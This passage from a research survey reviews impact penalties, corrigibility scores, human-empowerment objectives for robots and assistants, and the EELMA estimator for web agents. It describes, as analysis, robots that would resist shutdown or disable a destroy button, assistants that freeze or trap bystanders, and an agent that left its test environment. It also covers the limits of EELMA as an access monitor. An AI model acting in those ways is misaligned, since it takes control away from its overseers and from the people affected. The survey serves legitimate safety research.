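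Other recent work on language-model agents is closer to reachability because it examines whether an agent can undo each action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that the agent can only compensate for, and actions with no remedy. Examples, in the same order, would be reading a file, renaming it, cancelling a booking for a fee, and sending an email. Once an agent has taken an action without an exact inverse, a better model or prompt cannot remove the loss involved in reversing it. Developers can reduce that loss only by changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps.

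*POLAR* (2026) turns similar distinctions into numbers between 0 and 1. An action keeps its full weight if it has an exact inverse, loses part of that weight if the agent can only compensate for it, and scores 0 if it irreversibly uses something up. If the full weight is 1, a booking with a 20 per cent cancellation loss scores 0.8. These scores are far easier to calculate than the reachability of every state, but they depend on a correct description of what each tool does.

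### Preserving options as a lower priority

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to build such an agent from five separate scores, each with a larger weight than the next:

1. deferring to a human by waiting for approval;
2. keeping the off-switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible changes, measured by a version of AUP;
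5. doing the task.

The ranking matters because shutdown closes off nearly everything an agent could do. If preserving options ranked first, it could conflict with an instruction to shut down. In fourth place, it can restrain the agent as it pursues its task without overriding the human.

Nayebi adapts AUP to agents that cannot see the full state of the world. The fourth score is

U₄ = −(1/k) Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

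where the k auxiliary functions uᵢ give each state a value between 0 and 1, b is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, and b′ is its belief afterwards. One uᵢ might record whether the off-switch works, and another whether the power supply does. This version compares the values of states directly, without calculating what the agent could achieve later, so it protects an option only if one of the functions reflects it.

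The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh a safety violation. Suppose task scores lie between −1 and 1, and the smallest impact that counts lowers U₄ by 0.1. A harmful action can improve the task score by at most 2, so the fourth weight must be more than 20 times the fifth. With a ratio of 21, an impact of 0.1 carries a penalty of 2.1, which exceeds any possible task gain. If an impact of 0.05 were possible, its penalty would be only 1.05, and a task gain could outweigh it.

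Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent with suitable weights always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and minimises its impact. This result depends largely on the score for waiting, which makes waiting the best move whatever the task offers. We can therefore learn little from the proof about how well the option-preserving term would restrain an agent that acted without asking.

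A further theorem covers many rounds and imperfectly learned scores, but its guarantee about a meter of lost human control, which runs from 0 to 1, is very weak. Even if the agent commits no violation in 100 rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of the meter passing 0.5 is at most exp(−0.5²/200), or about 99.9 per cent. Nayebi also says that extending the AUP signal from chats of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to agents that work for hours will require richer training data.

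A ranking with no trade-offs would avoid the problem of small impacts, but could paralyse the agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for putting moral requirements strictly above users' instructions, but acknowledges that this becomes much harder when outcomes are uncertain. Almost any action has a tiny chance of closing off an option, so if the agent must minimise that chance before it considers the task, the task will rarely affect its choice. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead constructs goals under which an agent accepts updates through designated channels, without needing to rank preserved options.

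### Whose options the penalties protect

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) and relative reachability both measure what the agent can do as a stand-in for what people can do. This works when the agent and people depend on the same things, as when a broken lift leaves a hospital robot and the nurses with fewer places to go. It fails when the robot parks across a ward door, because the nurses lose an option but the robot does not.

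*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and related methods protect the agent's own options, and instead proposes a constraint based on harm to the recipient of the agent's actions. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent might satisfy a penalty on its own future options while still gaining influence over the world.

People can also lose influence while every state remains reachable. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers an assistant that leaves a bystander's possible outcomes in place but makes them depend less on what the bystander does. If the hospital robot took over the lift controls and carried patients wherever it judged best, every floor would still be reachable, but patients would no longer decide where they went.

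## Robots and assistants that protect human options

Some researchers have tried to make machines protect or increase the empowerment of the people around them, instead of penalising the machines for changes in their own options. The machines then have to estimate what those people could do, which is harder than estimating what they could do themselves.

### Three quantities in place of three laws

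In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented three laws for robots: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the other laws. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) argue that robots cannot reliably apply such rules, partly because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. They propose three quantities that a robot could calculate without understanding language. Each is a channel capacity from the actions of a person or robot to the later sensor readings of a person or robot.

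| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Asimov's law it roughly replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The human's | The human's | Do not harm people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The human's | The robot's | Obey orders |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Protect yourself |

A broken robot has no empowerment, so a robot that maximises its own empowerment will try not to break down. It may also avoid people. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that switched off automatically whenever it came within a fixed distance of a person. Its empowerment was zero within that distance, and how much it fell nearby depended on how well the robot could predict the person's path. They also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that kept out of the player's line of fire, because its model treated all of the player's possible actions, including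 shooting the companion, as equally likely. The companion fled less once its designers made the model assume that the player would never kill it.

A robot that maximises human empowerment can help without instructions. In another simulation, a laser barrier stopped a person but not the robot, which could block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and lower when it stood beside the person and got in the way. When the robot was far away, its position did not affect the person's empowerment, so it had no reason to come closer in case the person needed it later.

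Transfer empowerment provides that reason, because it is high where the person's actions affect the robot. In the simulation with automatic shutdown, it was highest in a ring around the person, where a step towards the robot would switch the robot off and a step away would not. When the robot instead copied the movements of anyone it could see, transfer empowerment was highest where it had a clear view of the person.

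Transfer empowerment rewards any reliable response, not just obedience, so a hospital robot that always turned left when a nurse waved right would score as well as one that turned right. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn such responses and use them as a simple command language.

### Dividing control between people and robots

The robot's own empowerment fell in the same ring where the person gained influence over the robot. Salge and Polani explain this by treating control over a shared part of the world as a limited resource. Suppose the hospital robot can wait in any of four rooms, two on each of two floors. If a nurse chooses the room, she determines both bits of information about the robot's location and the robot determines neither. If she chooses only the floor and the robot chooses the room on that floor, each determines 1 bit.

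A designer using all three quantities has to decide how to weigh them against each other. Ranking them strictly, as Asimov ranked his laws, would leave the lower two with almost no effect, because a robot can nearly always do something that slightly changes human empowerment. The game companion used a weighted sum instead. When two enemies attacked, it first saved itself while the player took minor damage, then killed the enemy threatening the player, and finally dealt with the other. Saving itself first broke Asimov's order, but it may have served the player better, since the player kept an ally. This depended on the companion correctly predicting that the player would survive the first shot.

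Salge and Polani conjecture that a long enough horizon would make the weights unnecessary. A robot that maximised human empowerment over years would look after itself and respond to people because they would need it later. But such a robot would also have a motive to resist shutdown whenever it predicted that people would have fewer options without it. With a short horizon, a robot would treat every restriction as a loss, even an environmental law that limits what people can do today to protect what they can do in future.

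### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

The usual way to build an assistant is to have it work out what the person wants and help with that. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this approach with one that ignores the person's goal and uses the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment, and c is its weight.

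In one test, a simulated person was in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

| What the assistant worked from | Success rate | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
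| Two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| The person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the goal worked best when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. When the list was long or lacked the right goal, the assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then stopped beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and neither made progress. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block because doing so would have given the person another place to go.

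Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so they gave one copilot an extra reward for how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random continuations. Each person played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the extra reward. The average landing rate was 33 per cent with the extra reward and 17 per cent without it.

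The copilot helped mainly by slowing and steadying the lander. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control of the lander higher, at 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. When Du and colleagues set the weight c too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering, which is consistent with the measure because a lander can no longer move once it is on the ground.

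The player and the copilot steered the same lander, so the reward measured what the lander could do regardless of who controlled it. A copilot that ignored the player could have earned just as much reward. The study is therefore weaker evidence that the copilot protected the player's options than that a steadier lander is easier to fly.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers who use language models often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rested on a wrong guess. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. Their method, Empower, starts from existing programs and needs no ratings from users:

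1. Pick a random point in a program.
2. Use a language model to estimate how probable the text after that point was, one token at a time.
3. Multiply the probabilities together, and keep the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

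The effective empowerment of the programmer's next token, meaning how much information it provides about the rest of the program, cannot exceed the token's entropy. A predictable token has low entropy, so the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it.

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with another language model playing the programmer. With Empower, the simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems was on average nearly three times as high as with an assistant trained on the same programs by ordinary fine-tuning (an increase of 192 per cent).

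In a double-blind study, 18 people each tried the Empower assistant and an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen said they preferred the Empower assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other model, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other model's. They also deleted less of the text they had accepted from the Empower assistant, at 9.6 characters per suggestion compared with 12.9.

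The study does not show how much of the benefit came from stopping at decisions. The Empower assistant's suggestions were about half as long, and people may prefer short ones. The simulations count against that explanation, since Empower also beat assistants trained to write a fixed 10 or 20 tokens. But the simulations used a threshold of about 0.80, while the study with people used 0.06. At 0.06, the assistant in the example would have written the fourth token too.

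Predictability is also an imperfect guide to which decisions matter. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to how the program runs. An insecure default setting may be easy to predict because most programmers use it, so the assistant would fill it in. A programmer who wanted something safer would then have to notice and delete it.

### What happens to bystanders

Helping one person can take options from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues simulated an assistant that served one user while a bystander pursued separate goals in the same 5-by-5 grid. Each person earned a reward for reaching a goal, and a new goal then appeared elsewhere. Only the assistant could move the boxes that blocked their way.

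Yang and colleagues measured each person's effective empowerment over three steps and added it up over the episode, giving later moments less weight. They counted a bystander as disempowered if this total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They tested 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each kind either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

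| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The training goal made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to remove it. When calculating the user's options, the assistant trained on empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

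The bystanders lost options in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them never helped the user.

That last case counts as a loss only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. The choice of baseline matters here much as it does for impact penalties. The random baseline also affects the bottom row of the table, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which makes a trained one look better.

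These percentages are not estimates of how often real assistants harm bystanders, because the program that generated the layouts placed boxes to trap the user at the start, and a layout counted however small the bystander's loss was. The differences between assistants are more informative, because they show that the harm depends on both the training goal and the layout.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which each person had to collect a key before entering a goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose significantly, but the user's fell. The method also requires the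 assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a hospital corridor full of visitors.

### A single score for everyone's power

The sum of two people's empowerment rises by the same amount whichever of them gains an extra bit. An assistant could therefore take away a patient's last choice and offset the loss by giving a doctor one more. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to prevent this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They build a measure of human power in stages, starting with the goals each person could attain.

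For each person h and possible goal g, they define a goal-attainment capability C. It is 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise

C(now) = γ × E[C(one step later)]

Here γ is a discount slightly below 1, and E averages over what may happen if the person pursues g in the way that people actually behave, mistakes included. C is therefore roughly the probability that the person would attain the goal, reduced for delay. The person's individual power is

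I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the measure favours reliability. Heitzig and Potham recommend a value of 2.

Suppose a patient uses a lift that can reliably reach two floors. Ignoring the discount, I is log₂(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. Another lift has four buttons, each of which leads to the right floor half the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random. I is then log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. If ζ were 1, both lifts would score 1 bit, because the expected number of attainable goals is the same. Squaring reduces the contribution of each half-reliable goal from 0.5 to 0.25, so the lift with two reliable floors scores higher.

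Heitzig and Potham justify the exponent of 2 by symmetry, since it puts complete control and complete chance equally far from zero. With four floors, a lift that always obeys gives the patient log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A lift that picks a floor at random, whatever the patient presses, gives log₂(4 × 0.25²), or −2 bits.

Empowerment also discounts unreliable options, but less heavily. It is 1 bit for the lift with two reliable floors and 0.21 bits for the lift with four half-reliable ones. Both measures equal log₂ k when a person can attain each of k separate outcomes with certainty. Heitzig and Potham also prove that, in a single choice, I is never lower than empowerment if ζ is 1, each outcome is a separate goal, and the person chooses perfectly. This no longer holds when the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower I but not empowerment.

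The next stage combines the individual scores:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum now runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly P penalises inequality. With ξ at 1, P is 0.68 when two people have 1 and 3 bits, and 1 when they have 2 bits each, so moving a bit from the stronger person to the weaker one raises P.

A higher ξ protects people with little power more strongly. Suppose eight people have 1 bit each and ξ is 3. The sum is 8 × 2⁻³ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum stays above 1 however much the other seven gain. To protect one person's last bit against gains to 1,000 others in this way, ξ would have to be about 10.

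The final score combines P over time and over possible futures, with extra weight on periods and outcomes in which people have little power. The robot then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked. Heitzig and Potham avoid strict maximisation because the score will probably miss some aspects of power, which a robot might damage by maximising the score.

### What the objective would make a robot do

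Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from simple mathematical examples, but do not test the objective in experiments. In one example, a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99. If the robot asks for confirmation once, the person's capability to get what they want rises from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the extra delay. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, since that measure does not account for mistakes.

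The results for shutdown are less reassuring. In one example, a person has a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can disable either. The person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless the person has a negligible chance of using it. The robot therefore preserves these options only while people seem unlikely to use them, which is a serious weakness in an emergency control.

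The robot in this example also cannot learn from an attempt to stop it, because it forms no beliefs about what people want. It therefore does not treat a button press as a sign that it may be doing something wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest building in a small probability that the robot will fail or become corrupted, mainly so that people do not depend on it too much. A robot that allowed for its own corruption might also assign some value to a working destroy button.

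### Mistaken models of people

All these methods depend on an estimate of what people can do. Suppose a patient can reliably reach four places, two of them only by the stairs. The patient's individual power is 2 bits, and locking the stairwell would reduce it to 1. If the robot wrongly estimates that the patient has only a one in ten chance of managing the stairs, it calculates the patient's power as log₂(2 + 2 × 0.1²), or about 1.01 bits. It therefore predicts that locking the stairwell would reduce the patient's power by only about 0.01 bits.

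Standard empowerment avoids this error by assuming that people make the best possible use of their actions, but it then counts routes that a confused patient will never find. Heitzig and Potham's approach is more realistic if its model of human behaviour is good. They warn, however, that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate model, and the robot would then calculate that it was protecting people when it was not.

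### Options that people do not want

More options can make a person worse off even when none of them is harmful. Heitzig and Potham's measure partly accounts for this, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long list. In one version of their model, a moderately careful person has 2.4 bits of power when choosing among 19 options and 1.5 bits when choosing among 100. A robot using the measure would therefore offer about 19 options, while one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

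The measure still gives every goal the same weight. If a patient can reliably choose among 64 colours for their bedroom wall, that contributes 6 bits, while a choice between having an operation and refusing it contributes 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the result. They suggest that a robot could give more weight to goals that people seem likely to have, and update those weights as it learns. This would make the measure more sensible but would also bring back the risk of inferring the wrong goal.

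### Influence over what people want

Counting a person's options does not measure changes in their wishes or beliefs. A patient who has been misled about an operation can still accept or refuse it, so their individual power stays the same. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot might even gain by misleading people about each other's intentions, if the false beliefs helped people coordinate and so attain more of their possible goals.

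Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one of their examples, a person who wants to protect a forest asks an AI system to write a public comment, and the comment misstates their position. The person has not lost the capacity to write their own comment, but the action does not express their values.

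The most common serious problem was severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential because transcripts rarely show what people do afterwards. But they found some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot and later regretted it, and some of them said "it wasn't me".

Asking users for their opinion may not solve the problem. Users gave a higher share of positive ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could reflect a conflict between short-term preferences and long-term interests, or a real wish to let someone else decide. They do not regard deference as harmful in itself, and a tired patient may have good reason to want fewer decisions. But a developer who trains an assistant on approval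 ratings cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a user willingly handed over a choice or was steered into it.

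## Estimating the empowerment of web-browsing agents

The empowerment of language-model agents that browse websites and call software tools is hard to measure because nobody can list the agents' states. A state may be a whole web page, which may never appear twice in the same form. Song and colleagues developed EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), which estimates empowerment from transcripts of what an agent saw and did. They wanted a measure of capability that needs no predefined tasks, because ordinary benchmarks can miss abilities nobody thought to test.

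EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves. If an agent takes action a in state s and is later in state s*, the quantity to average is

log₂ [P(s*|s, a) / P(s*|s)]

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The value is positive if the action made that later state more likely than it usually is from s.

Suppose an agent at a login page reaches the administration panel in one run in eight overall, but in half of the runs where it types the correct password. Typing the password and reaching the panel scores log₂(0.5/0.125), or 2 bits. Typing it and ending up elsewhere scores log₂(0.5/0.875), or −0.81 bits. The average for typing the password is 0.60 bits. The true average for an action is never negative, even though a single outcome can score below zero.

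As in the maze, an agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero, no matter how well it works, so the score depends partly on how varied its tasks are.

### Why counting fails on text

In a small game, researchers can estimate both probabilities by counting how often each action led from one state to another. Counting stops working when the same state can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues give the example of "agent is located at x=2,y=1" and "agent stands at x,y=2,1". A program that counts exact matches would treat these as two different states.

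In the extreme case where every description is unique, each state appears only once, with one action and one outcome, so both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is zero. Even an agent in full control of its surroundings would then appear to have no influence. When Song and colleagues had a language model reword the observations in a grid game, the average empowerment estimated by counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011 bits.

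### Subtracting two scores

EELMA replaces exact matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to pieces of text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The method has five steps:

1. Take a state from a transcript, the action the agent chose there, and a later state from the same transcript.
2. Turn each into an embedding and compress it to 32 numbers.
3. Train a network to pick the real later state out of a batch of 256, given the present state and action. The wrong answers come from other transcripts.
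4. Train it to do the same given only the present state.
5. Subtract the second score from the first, and average the result over the transcripts.

With enough training, the first score approximates the logarithm of how many times more common the later state is after this state and action than in the data as a whole. The second approximates the same quantity given the state alone. If the administration panel makes up 1/64 of all later states, the scores in the login example are log₂(0.5 × 64) = 5 bits and log₂(0.125 × 64) = 3 bits. The difference is 2 bits, as before. The panel's overall frequency cancels out, so EELMA doesn't need to estimate how common a page is.

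Some bias remains because each score includes an unknown constant, and the two constants may not cancel completely. The estimate also has a ceiling, since picking one state out of 256 can demonstrate at most 8 bits of information (log₂ 256). *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers et al., 2026) describes the same kind of ceiling in a related estimator.

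The training in steps 3 and 4 gives a lower bound on each amount of information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. If the true values are 5 and 3 bits and the estimates are 4.5 and 2, the estimated difference is 2.5 bits, while the true difference is 2. EELMA can therefore overestimate or underestimate empowerment, and it sometimes produces negative values, which are impossible for true empowerment.

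### Checks in two games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in games small enough for effective empowerment to be calculated directly. In Gridworld, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid had to reach a random goal among four boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it had to move four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, a rule that allows 81 arrangements. For individual states, EELMA's estimates correlated strongly with the directly calculated values.

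The estimates were less accurate in the Tower of Hanoi than in Gridworld. The typical error was 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where the true average was only 0.295 bits, and 0.056 bits in Gridworld.

Rewording barely changed EELMA's average estimate in Gridworld (0.149 bits before and 0.155 after). In the Tower of Hanoi, the average fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025, worse than the 0.082 that counting gave. Song and colleagues report a typical error of only 0.127 bits on the reworded Tower of Hanoi, which is hard to reconcile with an average that was 0.27 bits too low. The choice of words may partly explain the fall, since one version described disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

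The games also show that an agent can make much less use of its options than it could. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason in writing before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. The legal moves stayed the same, so the agents' maximum empowerment did not change. Letting the Tower of Hanoi agent see its last three steps raised its effective empowerment from about 0.3 bits to 0.4. An inspector who measures an agent under one set of instructions may therefore learn little about its effective empowerment under another.

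### Results on realistic websites

WebArena is a test environment with working copies of a code-hosting site (GitLab), a discussion forum (Reddit), an online shop and the shop's administration pages. Song and colleagues tested four models in it: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B. These are much older than current models, so the results are better evidence about the measure than about today's agents. The table gives the estimated empowerment of the three OpenAI models and the share of tasks each completed.

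| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shop administration | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |
| Shopping | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |

Song and colleagues compared empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on the first three sites and a flat relationship on Shopping. They suggest that the Shopping agents could already navigate the site well enough and failed because they reasoned poorly about prices.

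The correlations are strong but provide limited evidence. Ordinary correlations calculated from the published figures for the three OpenAI models are 0.94, 0.86 and 0.83, which suggests that each reported value is based on only three data points and excludes Qwen. Most of the agreement comes from GPT-4o, which ranked first on both measures at all three sites.

The correlation also depends on using discounted reward. It drops from 0.86 to 0.19 on Reddit and from 0.83 to 0.29 on the administration pages when the plain success rate is used instead. On both, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o but took more steps.

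### The login experiment

The most interesting result for safety came when Song and colleagues turned off WebArena's automatic login on the administration site. An agent then had to find a page that listed usernames and passwords, go to the login form and type them in. Logging in earned no reward of its own.

GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs (75%) when it could see its previous step, but in none of 20 runs when it could not. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs even with this memory. Testing GPT-4o only without memory would not have shown that a record of one earlier step was enough for it to log in most of the time.

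Song and colleagues then compared EELMA's scores for typing valid and invalid credentials. Valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094, averaged within each run and then across runs. The negative score is an estimation error, but the difference is statistically significant. EELMA had no labels marking which entries were valid or that logging in was important.

Most of the clear evidence came from passwords. Valid passwords averaged 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112, a significant difference. Valid usernames scored 0.204 bits more than invalid ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance because the agents typed only 22 invalid usernames. Song and colleagues point out that a valid username achieves nothing if the password is wrong.

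A monitor based on these scores could help a company notice that an agent had gained access to something important, even if nobody had thought to list that action as forbidden. Song and colleagues describe the method as a way to highlight moments when an agent gains unexpected access or influence. It adds about 5 per cent to the cost of collecting the WebArena transcripts.

However, the experiment does not yet provide a working alarm. With every typing action counted separately, valid passwords averaged 0.210 bits and invalid usernames 0.170 bits, so a threshold low enough to catch a typical valid password might also catch many invalid usernames. The experiment mainly compared valid and invalid typing, so it is unclear how often ordinary clicks score as high.

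EELMA also learns from past transcripts what usually follows an action. It had 137 successful logins to learn from, but there may be no similar example the first time an agent finds a new way into a system, which is when an alarm is most useful.

The score also cannot distinguish authorised from unauthorised access. The agents had to log in to do their tasks, and their standard instructions included the address of the password page. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power, and propose EELMA as a preliminary screen.

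### High scores for failing agents

Qwen did badly on the Reddit tasks, but its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment, most often for the real Reddit. It could reach many new pages on these outside sites, which raised its empowerment score without helping it complete any tasks.

EELMA failed here as a measure of task performance. It arguably did better as a safety monitor, because an inspector would want to know about an agent that leaves its test environment. But Qwen's score looked like that of an agent with ordinary control over the test site, and Song and colleagues had to examine the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong.

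Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more general reason to expect such cases. They simulated random one-step environments and scored states on three measures: a person's empowerment, the person's ability to attain goals, and how much the result revealed about which goal the person was pursuing. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

A different failure appeared in τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did discounted reward. In the retail tasks, the smaller models had higher empowerment.

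The three models completed only 3 to 7 per cent of the retail tasks. The smaller ones invented several kinds of invalid tool calls, and each kind produced a different error message. If an agent chooses among eight made-up commands with equal probability, and the system replies to each with an error that repeats the command, the agent's choice fully determines the reply. The mutual information between command and reply is then 3 bits, although no customer's order has changed.

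The choice of sensors caused a similar problem in the maze. An inspector could avoid counting error messages by defining the state as the contents of the order database instead of the text the agent receives. But then someone has to decide in advance which parts of the system matter, and EELMA was meant to reduce the need for such decisions.

Song and colleagues pooled the four models and four WebArena sites and found a rank correlation of only 0.39 between empowerment and discounted reward, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If the two measures were unrelated, 16 points would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in eight. The pooled correlation for τ-bench was higher, at 0.71, but it comes from six points and does not show the reversal in the retail tasks.

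### Why diversity measures did worse

Song and colleagues also tested simpler measures that need no neural network. Visitation entropy is the entropy of the states an agent visits, action entropy is the entropy of the actions it takes, and state coverage is the share of states it reaches. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with discounted reward.

| Measure | τ-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
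| Effective empowerment, as estimated by EELMA | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Share of visited states that were new | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Number of steps | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

The negative correlations in τ-bench arise mainly because the weaker models made more varied mistakes in the retail tasks. These mistakes were also a problem for EELMA, but it was the only measure with a clearly positive correlation in both settings.

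Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this favours actions with predictable outcomes. Visitation entropy and state coverage do not subtract this uncertainty, so an agent can score highly on both by wandering aimlessly.

Suppose a website has four pages, each with links to all four, including itself. One agent clicks a random link at every step. Another picks a page at random at the start of each run, goes there and stays. Over many runs, both visit every page equally often, so both have a visitation entropy of 2 bits. But the first agent's opening click doesn't help predict where it will be two steps later, because its next click is random, while the second agent's later page can be predicted exactly from its opening click. The mutual information between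 the opening click and the page two steps later is therefore 0 bits for the first agent and 2 bits for the second.

Action entropy has a related weakness, because an agent's actions may vary for reasons unrelated to its situation. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tested whether an agent's choice follows the information that should decide it and ignores irrelevant changes. One experiment asked six models to find the files responsible for 300 reported software bugs. A statistical model that included action entropy and self-reported confidence ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3 per cent of the time. Adding Jia's score raised this to 93.5 per cent.

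Jia's test measures how information affects an agent's actions, while empowerment measures how much those actions can affect outcomes. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might respond correctly to every instruction but act through a tool that has no effect.

### Outside tests and other measures

Garg and colleagues ran the closest thing to an outside test of EELMA, though one of them, Vivek Myers, led the earlier work on which EELMA's scoring method is based. They adapted EELMA to recorded data from simulated robots, including a four-legged robot in a maze and one that pushes a ball. The estimates were reasonable but noisy, and captured only the coarser trends. They judged the results by eye because nobody can calculate the true values for these robots.

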